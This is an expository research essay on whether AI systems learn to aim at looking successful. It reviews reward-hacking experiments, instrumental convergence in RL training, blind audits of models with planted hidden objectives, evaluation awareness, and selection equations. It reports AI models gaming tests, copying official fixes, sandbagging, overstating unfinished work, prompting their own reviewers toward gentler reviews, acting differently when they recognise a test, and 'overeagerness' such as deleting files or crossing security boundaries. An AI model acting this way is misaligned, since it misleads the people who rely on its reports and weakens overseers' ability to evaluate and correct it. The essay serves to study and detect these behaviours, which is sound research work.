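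Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also found that gaming spread unevenly between kinds of task. They taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded it for hacking coding tasks. In a model that hadn't been taught the rules, the same rewards raised the hacking rate on programming problems with contradictory tests from 3% to 38%. The models taught the rules also learned to hack, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules on other questions. Yet they still hacked less than the original model on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, which involve text rather than coding environments. The rewards seem to have taught them to hack code without much changing their behaviour on the text tasks.

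### When the checks mostly work

All these experiments were designed to reward bad behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could have a different effect. One worry is that it produces unintended intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. These would help with almost any final goal, so a capable system might learn to pursue them regardless of what its training rewards. This argument is known as instrumental convergence.

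Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this question by giving the same 76 scenarios to copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model saved at different points in training. In one scenario, the model manages three people, one of whom falls ill on the first day, and has to report to a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed an intermediate goal that nobody had asked for, such as deceiving the boss or avoiding shutdown.

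| Stage of training | Responses with such a goal, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% |
| Finished model | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The later increase to 35 could easily be chance, since the previous checkpoint the researchers tested, at step 175, had only 26. The fall after that is much harder to explain by chance, because it continued over several checkpoints. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, although the researchers didn't test the stages in between.

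Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking the answer to a mathematics problem gives a model little reason to deceive anyone or gather resources. This could explain why their result differs from that of MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who chose tasks that the model could cheat on. The Olmo developers, by contrast, were trying to reward correct work. If this explanation is right, the quality of the checks matters more than the use of reinforcement learning.

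The study has several weaknesses. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the finished model's responses but only 55% at the peak, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, so some later responses might have ended before the model proposed anything. Above all, the test measures what a model writes. As the researchers acknowledge, a model could write less about deception because it is less inclined to deceive or because it is less likely to express such thoughts. They also didn't measure whether the model's answers looked better than they were.

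### Hacking in developers' own training

Developers who try to reward correct work still reward some hacks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training runs looked up existing solutions instead of writing their own. On one SWE-bench task, a model found the official fix in the project's history, applied it and checked that it worked. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the same behavior. Its developers built a separate AI agent to search their training tasks for leaks, fixed what it found and reran it until it could no longer find a successful exploit.

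It is difficult to catch every fault in a set of tasks before training begins. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training, despite an audit beforehand. Some of the faults were in public collections that other developers also use. Until someone finds such a fault, training keeps rewarding behavior that exploits it.

Copying the official repair isn't quite the same as faking success, because the program works afterwards. A user might be happy with the copied repair, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the model could work out the repair itself. A model that learned this habit would be taking shortcuts to a real result, which may not lead it to present unfinished work as finished.

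Models sometimes turn to shortcuts even when they can do the task without them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses number puzzles where the model can also edit the tests. It reports that models able to solve the puzzles honestly stopped doing so during training, because the exploit earned a high reward with less effort.

Some hacking also looks deliberate. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems usually found hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose a hack. Deliberate cheating is more like pursuing a goal than accidental cheating is, but a model can cheat deliberately on a programming test without aiming to look successful on other tasks.

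### Claude's unfinished work

The broadest claim about deployed systems comes from Ryan Greenblatt, the heavy user of Claude whose impressions Redwood Research published in April 2026. He once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and on its own to reproduce a published experiment and then try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report.

The reports looked thorough. They often contained a long list of completed work, sometimes with check marks, but little or nothing about what was unfinished. The unfinished parts tended to be the harder ones, especially where a reader couldn't easily tell whether the model had finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the model might reply that it had left it for future work or had run out of time, although nobody had set a deadline. It responded much better when a human user only hinted that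 something needed doing.

On very difficult tasks, Greenblatt found that the models quite often cheated without making this clear. Their write-ups sometimes convinced other AI systems, occasionally even a reviewer he had told to look for that exact kind of cheating. When a model started its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. The models trained on *School of Reward Hacks* similarly preferred less knowledgeable graders, although Greenblatt tentatively attributes the behavior he saw to a general tendency to play down problems.

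He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. He thinks this "apparent-success-seeking" comes mostly from a collection of habits, reinforced by something like motivated reasoning. He suspects the main cause is how hard-to-check tasks are graded. For example, if a grader notices a failed attempt more easily than a missing one, training rewards a model for leaving out the parts it might get wrong.

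The different treatment of AI reviewers and human users is also consistent with a set of separate habits, since a system with one consistent aim of looking successful would have as much reason to satisfy one as the other. However, the user makes the final judgment of the work, so a system that aimed for the user's approval might also treat the two differently.

This account rests mainly on one researcher's use of two models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. He often let them run for a long time without supervision, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He also considered other people's impressions, and some told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at vaguely specified tasks.

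### System cards and cheating on measurements

Developers publish their own evidence in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models, but he didn't find them very well aligned. He thinks the difference comes partly from his unusual tasks and partly from Anthropic relying too heavily on its own tests and staff experience. He suspects that commercial incentives or other biases may account for the rest, but he can't show this. A company's tests could easily miss the problem if they mostly involve short tasks with clear answers.

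The cards do report a related problem that Anthropic calls "overeagerness". To finish a difficult task, a model may use a password-like key that it shouldn't use, delete files or cross a security boundary. Greenblatt has seen only a little of this himself, but suspects it has a similar cause.

The same training could produce both overeagerness and stopping early, even though they look like opposites. An overeager model breaks rules to get the job done, while a model that stops early leaves the job unfinished and claims it is finished. If a program checks the result, the model has to produce something that passes, and breaking a rule may help. If a person or another model reads a report instead, a confident report may be enough.

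Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating.

Suppose a model passes 60 out of 100 four-hour tasks, but cheats on 15 of the 60. If cheating counts as success, the model's pass rate is 60%, so its time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is longer than four hours. If cheating counts as failure, the rate is 45%, and the time horizon is shorter than four hours. If the evaluators leave out the 15 tasks, the rate is 45 out of 85, or about 53%. None of these rates is obviously right, because nobody knows how many of the 15 tasks the model could have completed honestly.

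METR's finding covers how much a model cheats when tested, but doesn't settle why it cheats. In August 2026, METR also concluded that OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face that July seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Ability, context limits and imitation

A model might oversell its work because it doesn't realise the work is bad. Greenblatt says it is often hard to tell a lack of ability from misalignment, and he found the models surprisingly gullible about one another's claims. A model that believes another system's exaggerated report will repeat the exaggeration in good faith. But ignorance doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.5 left parts out and then immediately admitted it when he asked, because the model had the information, even if it wasn't using it when it wrote the report.

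Limits on context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, could explain some of the early stopping. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. If training had cut off attempts that ran too long and counted them as failures, the model could have learned to stop in time. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens but tended to stop between about 500,000 and 700,000, so the limit itself wasn't forcing it to stop. It might have carried over a habit from training with shorter limits. In either case, the need to stop doesn't explain why the model would claim to have finished.

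Imitation of human writing may explain the excuses. Research papers often leave things for "future work", and people often blame a lack of time for what they haven't done. A model could repeat these phrases because they usually appear at that point in a report, without aiming to mislead the reader. Recent training data probably also contains reports by earlier AI systems that overstated their work. Imitation is a weaker explanation for which parts the model skips, since the model would also have to learn from human writing to leave out the parts that are hard to check.

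Models may also prefer guessing to giving up simply because right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, without any general aim of looking successful. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers this only as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts on difficult science questions.

These explanations lead to different predictions about future models. If models oversell their work only because they are near the limit of their ability, they should keep doing so on tasks that are equally hard for them, even as they improve. If grading is the cause, better grading should reduce the problem. Greenblatt made forecasts for tasks as hard for new models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually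 eliminated. He expects similar behaviour to last longest where experts disagree about what good work looks like, since developers would have the most trouble improving the grading there.

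## How can one tell what a system is aiming at?

Different aims can produce the same behaviour, so to find out which one a system has, researchers need a situation in which the aims would lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues created one by moving the coin away from the end of the level. With a language model, researchers can change what the grader is able to check and tell the model truthfully about the change.

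### One task under three conditions

Suppose a company asks a system to compare 40 figures in a financial report with the original spreadsheets and mark each figure "verified" or "not verified". Ten of the spreadsheets are missing, so an honest system can verify only 30 figures. A program adds one point for each "verified" mark, but subtracts two points instead if it can detect that the mark is false. A manager who wants the job finished reads the work but does not affect the score. A log records which spreadsheets the system opened. The company runs the task many times, changing only who can see the log, and always tells the system who that is.

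| What the system aims at | Program and manager see the log | Nobody sees the log | Only the manager sees the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Marks 30 as verified | Marks 30 | Marks 30 |
| Approval | Marks 30 | Marks 40 | Marks 30 |
| A high score | Marks 30 | Marks 40 | Marks 40 |

If nobody sees the log, a system that aims at correctness still marks 30 figures, while the others mark all 40. If only the manager sees it, a false "verified" would annoy the manager but still earn a point, so a system that aims at approval would mark 30 and one that aims at the score would mark 40. A system that marks everything "verified" out of habit would mark 40 in every column, a pattern that none of the three aims would produce. Testing for other aims from the earlier list, such as apparent success, would require further conditions.

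The note about the log has to be true. If developers often misled models about their graders, later models could learn this from published research and stop believing such notes. Even if the note is true, a system may read "nobody can see the log" as a hint that the company wants 40 ticks. Adding a plain request for an accurate count to all three conditions would make that reading much less likely.

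In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through small text mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference would have done so about half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

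The researchers add that, when there was no door, 75% of the model's inefficient moves were towards the key. This figure needs a baseline, because an agent moving at random would also move towards the key quite often. The results also don't establish that the model had collecting keys as a goal. Keys in games and puzzles nearly always have a use, and the instructions had explained what the key was, so the model may have assumed that it would need the key.

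### Blind audits

A test like this works only if the researchers already have candidate aims in mind. In a blind audit, investigators have to discover the aim themselves.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Its intended goal is close to the one at issue here, since the model was meant to pursue whatever a flawed judge would rate highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective.

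One technique from that study is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another is to give it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Both can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

An open copy of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, has 52 known behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of them arose by generalisation, without direct training. This supports the view that the model has a general aim rather than a set of separate habits, but only weakly, because a single such behaviour could also have spread from a similar one.

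Blind audits don't always succeed. In a later game, one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify them. Ten detection methods failed to do so reliably. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, since nobody can investigate the same model blind twice.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several of these behaviours concern appearances, such as flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, and passing off hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

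The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful tool. This tool had a second model write many different openings for the target model to continue, and gave the agent all the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the investigations.

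Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded with only 22.2% of those that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A system that picks up an aim from years of ratings would also learn from examples of behaviour rather than from a description, so the lower figure may be the better guide for such a system.

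Some of the agent's failures resembled a human investigator's. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had summaries that described the behavior directly. When a tool pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. It succeeded only 22.3% of the time with this tool.

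All 56 models had something to find, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none. A developer who received ten guesses about a real system would have to work out which, if any, was right.

### Teaching models to describe themselves

It would be quicker to ask the system what it is aiming at, if one could trust the answer. Several research teams have tried to train systems to answer more reliably.

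In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answered a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said honestly whether its answer had been true. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in its instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Before the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to having one and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

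The training had involved only factual mistakes, so this honesty spread surprisingly far. But the model could read the secret objective in its instructions. Nobody writes down an aim that emerges from training, and a system might be willing to reveal such an aim but unable to describe it.

Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of a model, each to behave in a known way. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They could attach this adapter to a copy it had not been trained on. With this tool, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best one, so the improvement may be very small.

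They also tried the adapter on the copy of Marks and colleagues' model. Across 100 general questions, 16 of the 52 behaviours came out with the adapter and 2 without it. However, the model never stated the aim behind all of them, which was to score well with reward models. The adapter had learned from copies that mostly had one behaviour each, so it may never have learned to look for a common purpose. A developer who relied on it would have received a list of odd habits and might well have fixed them one at a time.

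In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a new adapter for each model they investigate. They measure how the model's internal activity on its own training examples differs from its activity on ordinary ones, then train the adapter to keep that difference present while the model answers general questions about itself. They compare these adapters with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on eight versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one of which has no hidden behavior.

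| Method and test | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, secret objective in the instructions | Nearly all runs (F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect) | 0–1% of runs with no secret objective |
| Shenoy and colleagues, two sandbagging models | 33.0% of answers described sandbagging | 15.8% of answers from similar models that don't sandbag |
| Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, tested by Kutsyk and Zieliński | 39% of questions | 59% of all answers described a wrong behaviour |
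| Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter | 66% of questions | 29% of all answers described a wrong behaviour |

In the last two rows, a question counts as a success if any of five answers is right, so the hit rates look better than they would with one answer per question.

The false alarms are a serious problem for anyone auditing a real system. By the figures in the second row, a sandbagging model is about twice as likely as another model to give an answer that describes sandbagging. If one model in ten sandbags, one such answer raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to about 19%. Many answers from the same model would be stronger evidence, but with only two sandbagging models it is hard to know how stable these rates are.

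Kutsyk and Zieliński's training may encourage false alarms because it uses answers that begin by agreeing that something about the model is unusual. Their method also requires the training data, which outside auditors rarely have.

They did check whether the adapter was merely repeating that data, by testing five checkpoints of a model that was learning to switch into French whenever a certain code appeared. All five adapters had access to the same data. At the two checkpoints where the model had hardly learned the behaviour, the adapter reported it on at most 8% of questions. Once the model switched reliably, the figure was above 50%. The reports therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned.

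### What internal evidence adds

A system can fail a behavioural test because it has a different aim or because it can't do the task. Internal evidence can sometimes distinguish the two. In the maze study, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover the model's position, the goal's location and the model's planned moves. They found a rough internal map, and the model's moves mostly fit it. If the model went the wrong way, the researchers could therefore ask whether it had misplaced the goal or was heading for something else.

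The probes also showed that after the model reasoned, its activity contained less information about the layout and later moves, and more about the next move. Researchers looking for long-term plans might therefore find less if they examine only the activity just before the model acts.

A similar probe could help detect bluffing. If a system's internal activity shows that it represents the ten spreadsheets as missing, but it writes "verified" in its report, an honest mistake is unlikely. The maze study doesn't show how to find an unknown aim, because the researchers had told the model where to go and knew what to look for. A probe can also detect information that the system never uses. And a probe that works on one model may fail on another, as happened when Wen and colleagues tried one that had detected a sleeper agent.

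Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which people can give labels such as "legal language" or "apology". An investigator can look through the active features without deciding beforehand what to search for. One AuditBench model was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features about regulation and criticism of government. Two tools that used only the model's text did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts each.

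Across all the models, sparse autoencoders helped very little. For the model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have connected this feature to the hard-coding, so these results partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5.

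### Good results that come about in different ways

Even complete access to a system's internal activity might not be enough to tell what it is aiming at. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a system that chooses actions by predicting what people will observe afterwards. Some actions lead to good-looking observations because things went well, and others because somebody tampered with the cameras. The center hopes to tell these cases apart using only the fact that different mechanisms inside the system produce the two predictions.

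The essay illustrates the difficulty with a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, the method picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* after division by *n*. Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every *a* because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its three factors, all happen to divide 560.

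For most purposes such exceptions are too rare to matter. But if someone uses the test to search for a number with another property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return an exception like 561, and the test result won't reveal the error. Similarly, a long search for highly rated summaries can find ones that are rated highly for reasons other than accuracy.

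Mathematicians have better tests that catch these exceptions, but they didn't find them until the 1970s, long after the simple test. A system might likewise learn to predict good-looking results when nobody, including the system, has an efficient way to tell which of them are real. In that case, neither reading its internal activity nor training it to answer honestly would help.

The author guesses there is about a 20% chance that one can always tell different mechanisms apart well enough to rule out tampering. This estimate is about the worst case, and the author knows of no clear example of two mechanisms that nobody can distinguish. One fallback is to make the measurements so robust that faking a good result is harder than achieving one. For the summariser, this could simply mean giving readers the original reports.

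### Models that recognise a test

All the behavioural evidence so far depends on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, might behave differently in tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The score was how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones, though all three companies have since released newer models.

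These scores depend a good deal on the method. Changing the wording of the question could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. About 11% of the variation in the answers came from which model had written the assistant's side of the real conversations, and every model rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5's responses as the most like real use. Some of what looks like evaluation awareness may therefore be sensitivity to writing style.

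Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. They also cite some evidence of unprompted awareness. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

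Recognising tests could greatly change a model's results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 80% of the tests for this misbehaviour and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show a rate of 4%. If an older model is just as bad but recognises only 60% of the tests, its rate will be 8%, and the developer will think that the newer model misbehaves half as often.

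A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, because the model may behave worse if it works out that nothing in the simulation is real.

In the spreadsheet example, the system knows that the company is grading it. A system with a long-term aim might suspect that somebody is also watching for false ticks, and mark 30 figures in all three conditions, just as a system that aims at correctness would. Marking 40 when nobody can see the log is good evidence that a system doesn't aim at correctness, but marking 30 is much weaker evidence that it does.

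Researchers have some ways to reduce the problem. Several groups have altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and found that this changed how models behaved in safety tests. Another method takes a real conversation, removes the assistant's last reply and has the model being tested write a replacement, so that nearly everything it reads is genuine. Li and colleagues found that this didn't remove the influence of whichever model wrote the rest of the conversation.

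### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much research on the hidden aims of AI systems isn't yet rigorous enough to support strong claims in either direction. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

In one of those attempts, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". But her trainers hadn't worked out how often she would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, recorded and counted its signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising, much as Clever Hans's questioners had. Its longest sequence of signs was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

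Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on stories in AI research. People often repeat a claim from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. They less often mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser for the model.

Critics also object that some studies lack controls. In one well-known experiment on sandbagging, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This shows that models can do so on request, but not that they would do so otherwise. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and interpret its wavering as resistance to shutdown. The same wavering between two harmless options, such as desserts, would not cause concern.

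Their last complaint is about language that attributes human mental states to models. For instance, a study of evaluation awareness may show that a model can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. Concluding that the model knows during a conversation that it is being tested requires a further inference. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' results.

One reply is that a single clear case shows that something can happen, which may be all a developer needs to know before taking precautions. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early reports can be worth publishing, but they object to treating evidence as stronger because the danger would be serious. If the stakes are high enough, a developer can act on weak evidence while acknowledging that it is weak.

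Their criticism applies to some of the evidence here. The audits used models whose aims researchers had planted on purpose, so they test the auditors and can't show how often ordinary training produces such aims. Greenblatt's account of Claude's unfinished work is detailed and careful, but it has no control condition. A study that claimed to find an aim of looking successful would be much more convincing if the researchers:

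- wrote down beforehand what each possible aim predicts, and did the same for duller explanations such as a fixed habit, an honest mistake or an implied instruction
- compared conditions that differ in only one respect, such as who can see the log
- repeated the test with a harmless version of the same conflict
- counted every run, rather than picking out the most striking ones
- checked that the system could do the task and had the information that its report left out
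- used several models, and situations unlike those in training
- measured how easily each model recognised the test
- kept words like "pretend" and "deceive" for cases where they had ruled out simpler descriptions.

A moderate number of runs can be enough. Suppose the system marks all 40 figures in 30% of runs when nobody can see the log, and in 10% when the program and the manager can see it. With 20 runs of each, a difference that large could easily be due to chance. With 50 of each, chance would produce a difference that large in only about one in a hundred experiments.

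## How can the selection itself be measured?

Even convincing evidence that a system aims to look successful wouldn't show where that aim came from. An evaluation may have selected for it, or it may have come from pretraining, the fine-tuning data or chance. Biologists have a similar problem when a population changes over time, and they use a few short equations to work out how much of the change selection can explain.

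### Four candidates and their successors

Suppose a developer has four candidate models, which agree with users' false claims 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. Users give the last two the best ratings, so the developer keeps only those. All four candidates average 25%, and the two it keeps average 35%. The difference of 10 percentage points is the selection differential, which is the average of a trait among the models kept minus its average among all candidates.

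To calculate the differential for sycophancy, the developer has to measure sycophancy in the discarded models too, so an outsider who can test only the released models can't calculate it. Each trait has its own differential. When the developer chose one model out of 25 and appeal varied more than quality, the differential was 3.5 for appeal and 0.9 for quality. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the true score, but a differential can describe any trait, including one that nobody meant to score.

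The breeder's equation predicts what happens in the next generation:

R = h² · S

*S* is the selection differential, *R* is the change in the population's average, and *h²* is the heritability, or the share of the differential that carries over. If 60% carries over, sycophancy rises by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and the successors average 31%.

Heritability in animals is below 100% partly because some differences between parents don't come from their genes. A cow may give more milk because she has better grass. Similarly, a model may look more sycophantic than its rivals because of the particular questions in the test, and later training may undo some of the real difference. Successors should inherit more of that difference if they start from the surviving models' parameters than if the developer only reuses the training recipe.

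The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, keeps a full account of the change:

change in the average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is a candidate's sycophancy, *w* is its number of successors, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and *Δz* is the difference in sycophancy between a candidate and its successors. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more sycophantic candidates leave more successors. E is the average over all candidates.

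If each surviving model has one successor, the values of *w* are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and *w̄* is 0.5. The covariance is the average of *w · z* minus the product of the two averages, or 17.5 − 0.5 × 25 = 5. Dividing by *w̄* gives 10, the same as the selection differential. The successors average 31%, 4 points below their parents' average, so the second term is −4 and the total change is 10 − 4 = 6.

The second term becomes more useful when developers keep training the models they choose. Suppose the developer trains the two chosen models on users' ratings, and their average sycophancy rises to 45%. The total increase is then 20 points, 10 from choosing those models and 10 from training them afterwards. The equation therefore separates the effect of selection from the effect of training, as long as someone measures the models at each stage. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias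 law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the same equation to learning algorithms.

### Why models are not livestock

The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't fail in the way a theory can. But to use it, we have to know which successors belong to which parents. This is often unclear for AI models, because developers merge models, train one on another's outputs and borrow methods from candidates they discarded.

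The breeder's equation makes the much stronger assumptions that the relationship between parents and offspring is linear and that a trait's average would stay the same without selection. Developers often break the second assumption on purpose, because they fine-tune models to change them.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides some evidence of this. It examined the listings of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It built family trees linking each fine-tuned model to the one it started from, then compared the terms in the models' listings. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, as one would expect, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were also more like each other than like the parent.

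If mutations were random, two siblings would differ more from each other than a child differs from its parent, because two sets of changes would separate the siblings and only one would separate the child from its parent. Siblings can be closer to each other only if their changes tend to go in the same direction. Licences are a clear example. About 15% of some 320,000 fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of these changes fitted a single ordering that runs roughly from restrictive to permissive licences.

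These traits are licences, languages, tasks and documentation, so we can't learn from the study how strongly sycophancy carries over. Some of the resemblance may also come from the software used to publish models, since about 30% of the derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Still, the same problem could easily arise with behaviour. If nearly all fine-tuning made models a little more agreeable, that change would be counted as selection in the breeder's equation.

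A developer can correct for this by also making successors from candidates chosen at random. If sycophancy rises from 25% to 29% in those successors, 4 points of the rise in the selected candidates' successors would have happened without the selection.

With so few candidates, the differential could also arise by chance. There are six ways to choose two models out of four, and one of them pairs the two most sycophantic models, so a developer who chose at random would get a differential of 10 points one time in six. Biologists usually study many more individuals, and a developer would need to see the same pattern over many choices before attributing it to the ratings.

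The ratings may also have favoured a different trait that tends to accompany sycophancy. If users like warm models and warm models tend to flatter, sycophancy will have a positive differential even if nobody rewards flattery itself. Biologists separate these effects by estimating how success depends on each trait while holding the others constant. Four candidates are far too few for this, but preference datasets contain thousands of comparisons.

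### Reading the rewarded traits from preference data

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) is a free tool that looks for traits people reward. It takes pairs of answers that people have already compared and has a language model judge which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, such as confidence. It then checks how often people preferred that answer. The tool reports a "strength" for each trait:

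strength = share of pairs where the answers differ in the trait × (2p − 1)

where *p* is how often people chose the answer with more of the trait. If the answers differ in half of the pairs and people choose the more confident one 60% of the time, the strength is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A negative value means that people tended to choose the answer with less of the trait.

Votes from Chatbot Arena favored structured formatting with a strength of 0.17 and length with 0.16. Factual correctness had a strength of 0.11, barely more than confidence at 0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty counted against an answer, at −0.05. However, a language model judged factual correctness. If it rated confident mistakes as correct, the votes rewarded real correctness less than the 0.11 suggests.

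The tool can also compare judges who saw the same answers. In the MultiPref dataset, the strength of selection for length was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert judgements, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing the non-experts with experts would therefore have reduced the reward for length somewhat, while replacing them with GPT-4 Turbo would have left it about the same.

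Findeis and colleagues mostly test traits they chose in advance, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, derive the traits from the data. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder represents each pair with about four of its 32 features. A language model then uses examples to write a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis".

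The researchers estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. Among Reddit users, giving a definite, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.

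Movva and colleagues also distinguish between the preferences people express and those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are equally cautious, the choices can't show whether people like caution. Similarly, when selecting among models, the covariance in the Price equation is zero if no candidate differs in the trait, however strongly the judges would have rewarded it. A developer could therefore find no selection for flattery among four equally flattering models, but strong selection for it after adding a fifth that flatters more.

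The features predict people's choices about two thirds as well as a trained reward model does, measured by how far each improves on guessing. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because the numerical representations they used probably don't capture whether an answer is right. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding the trait that matters most here, looking correct while being wrong.

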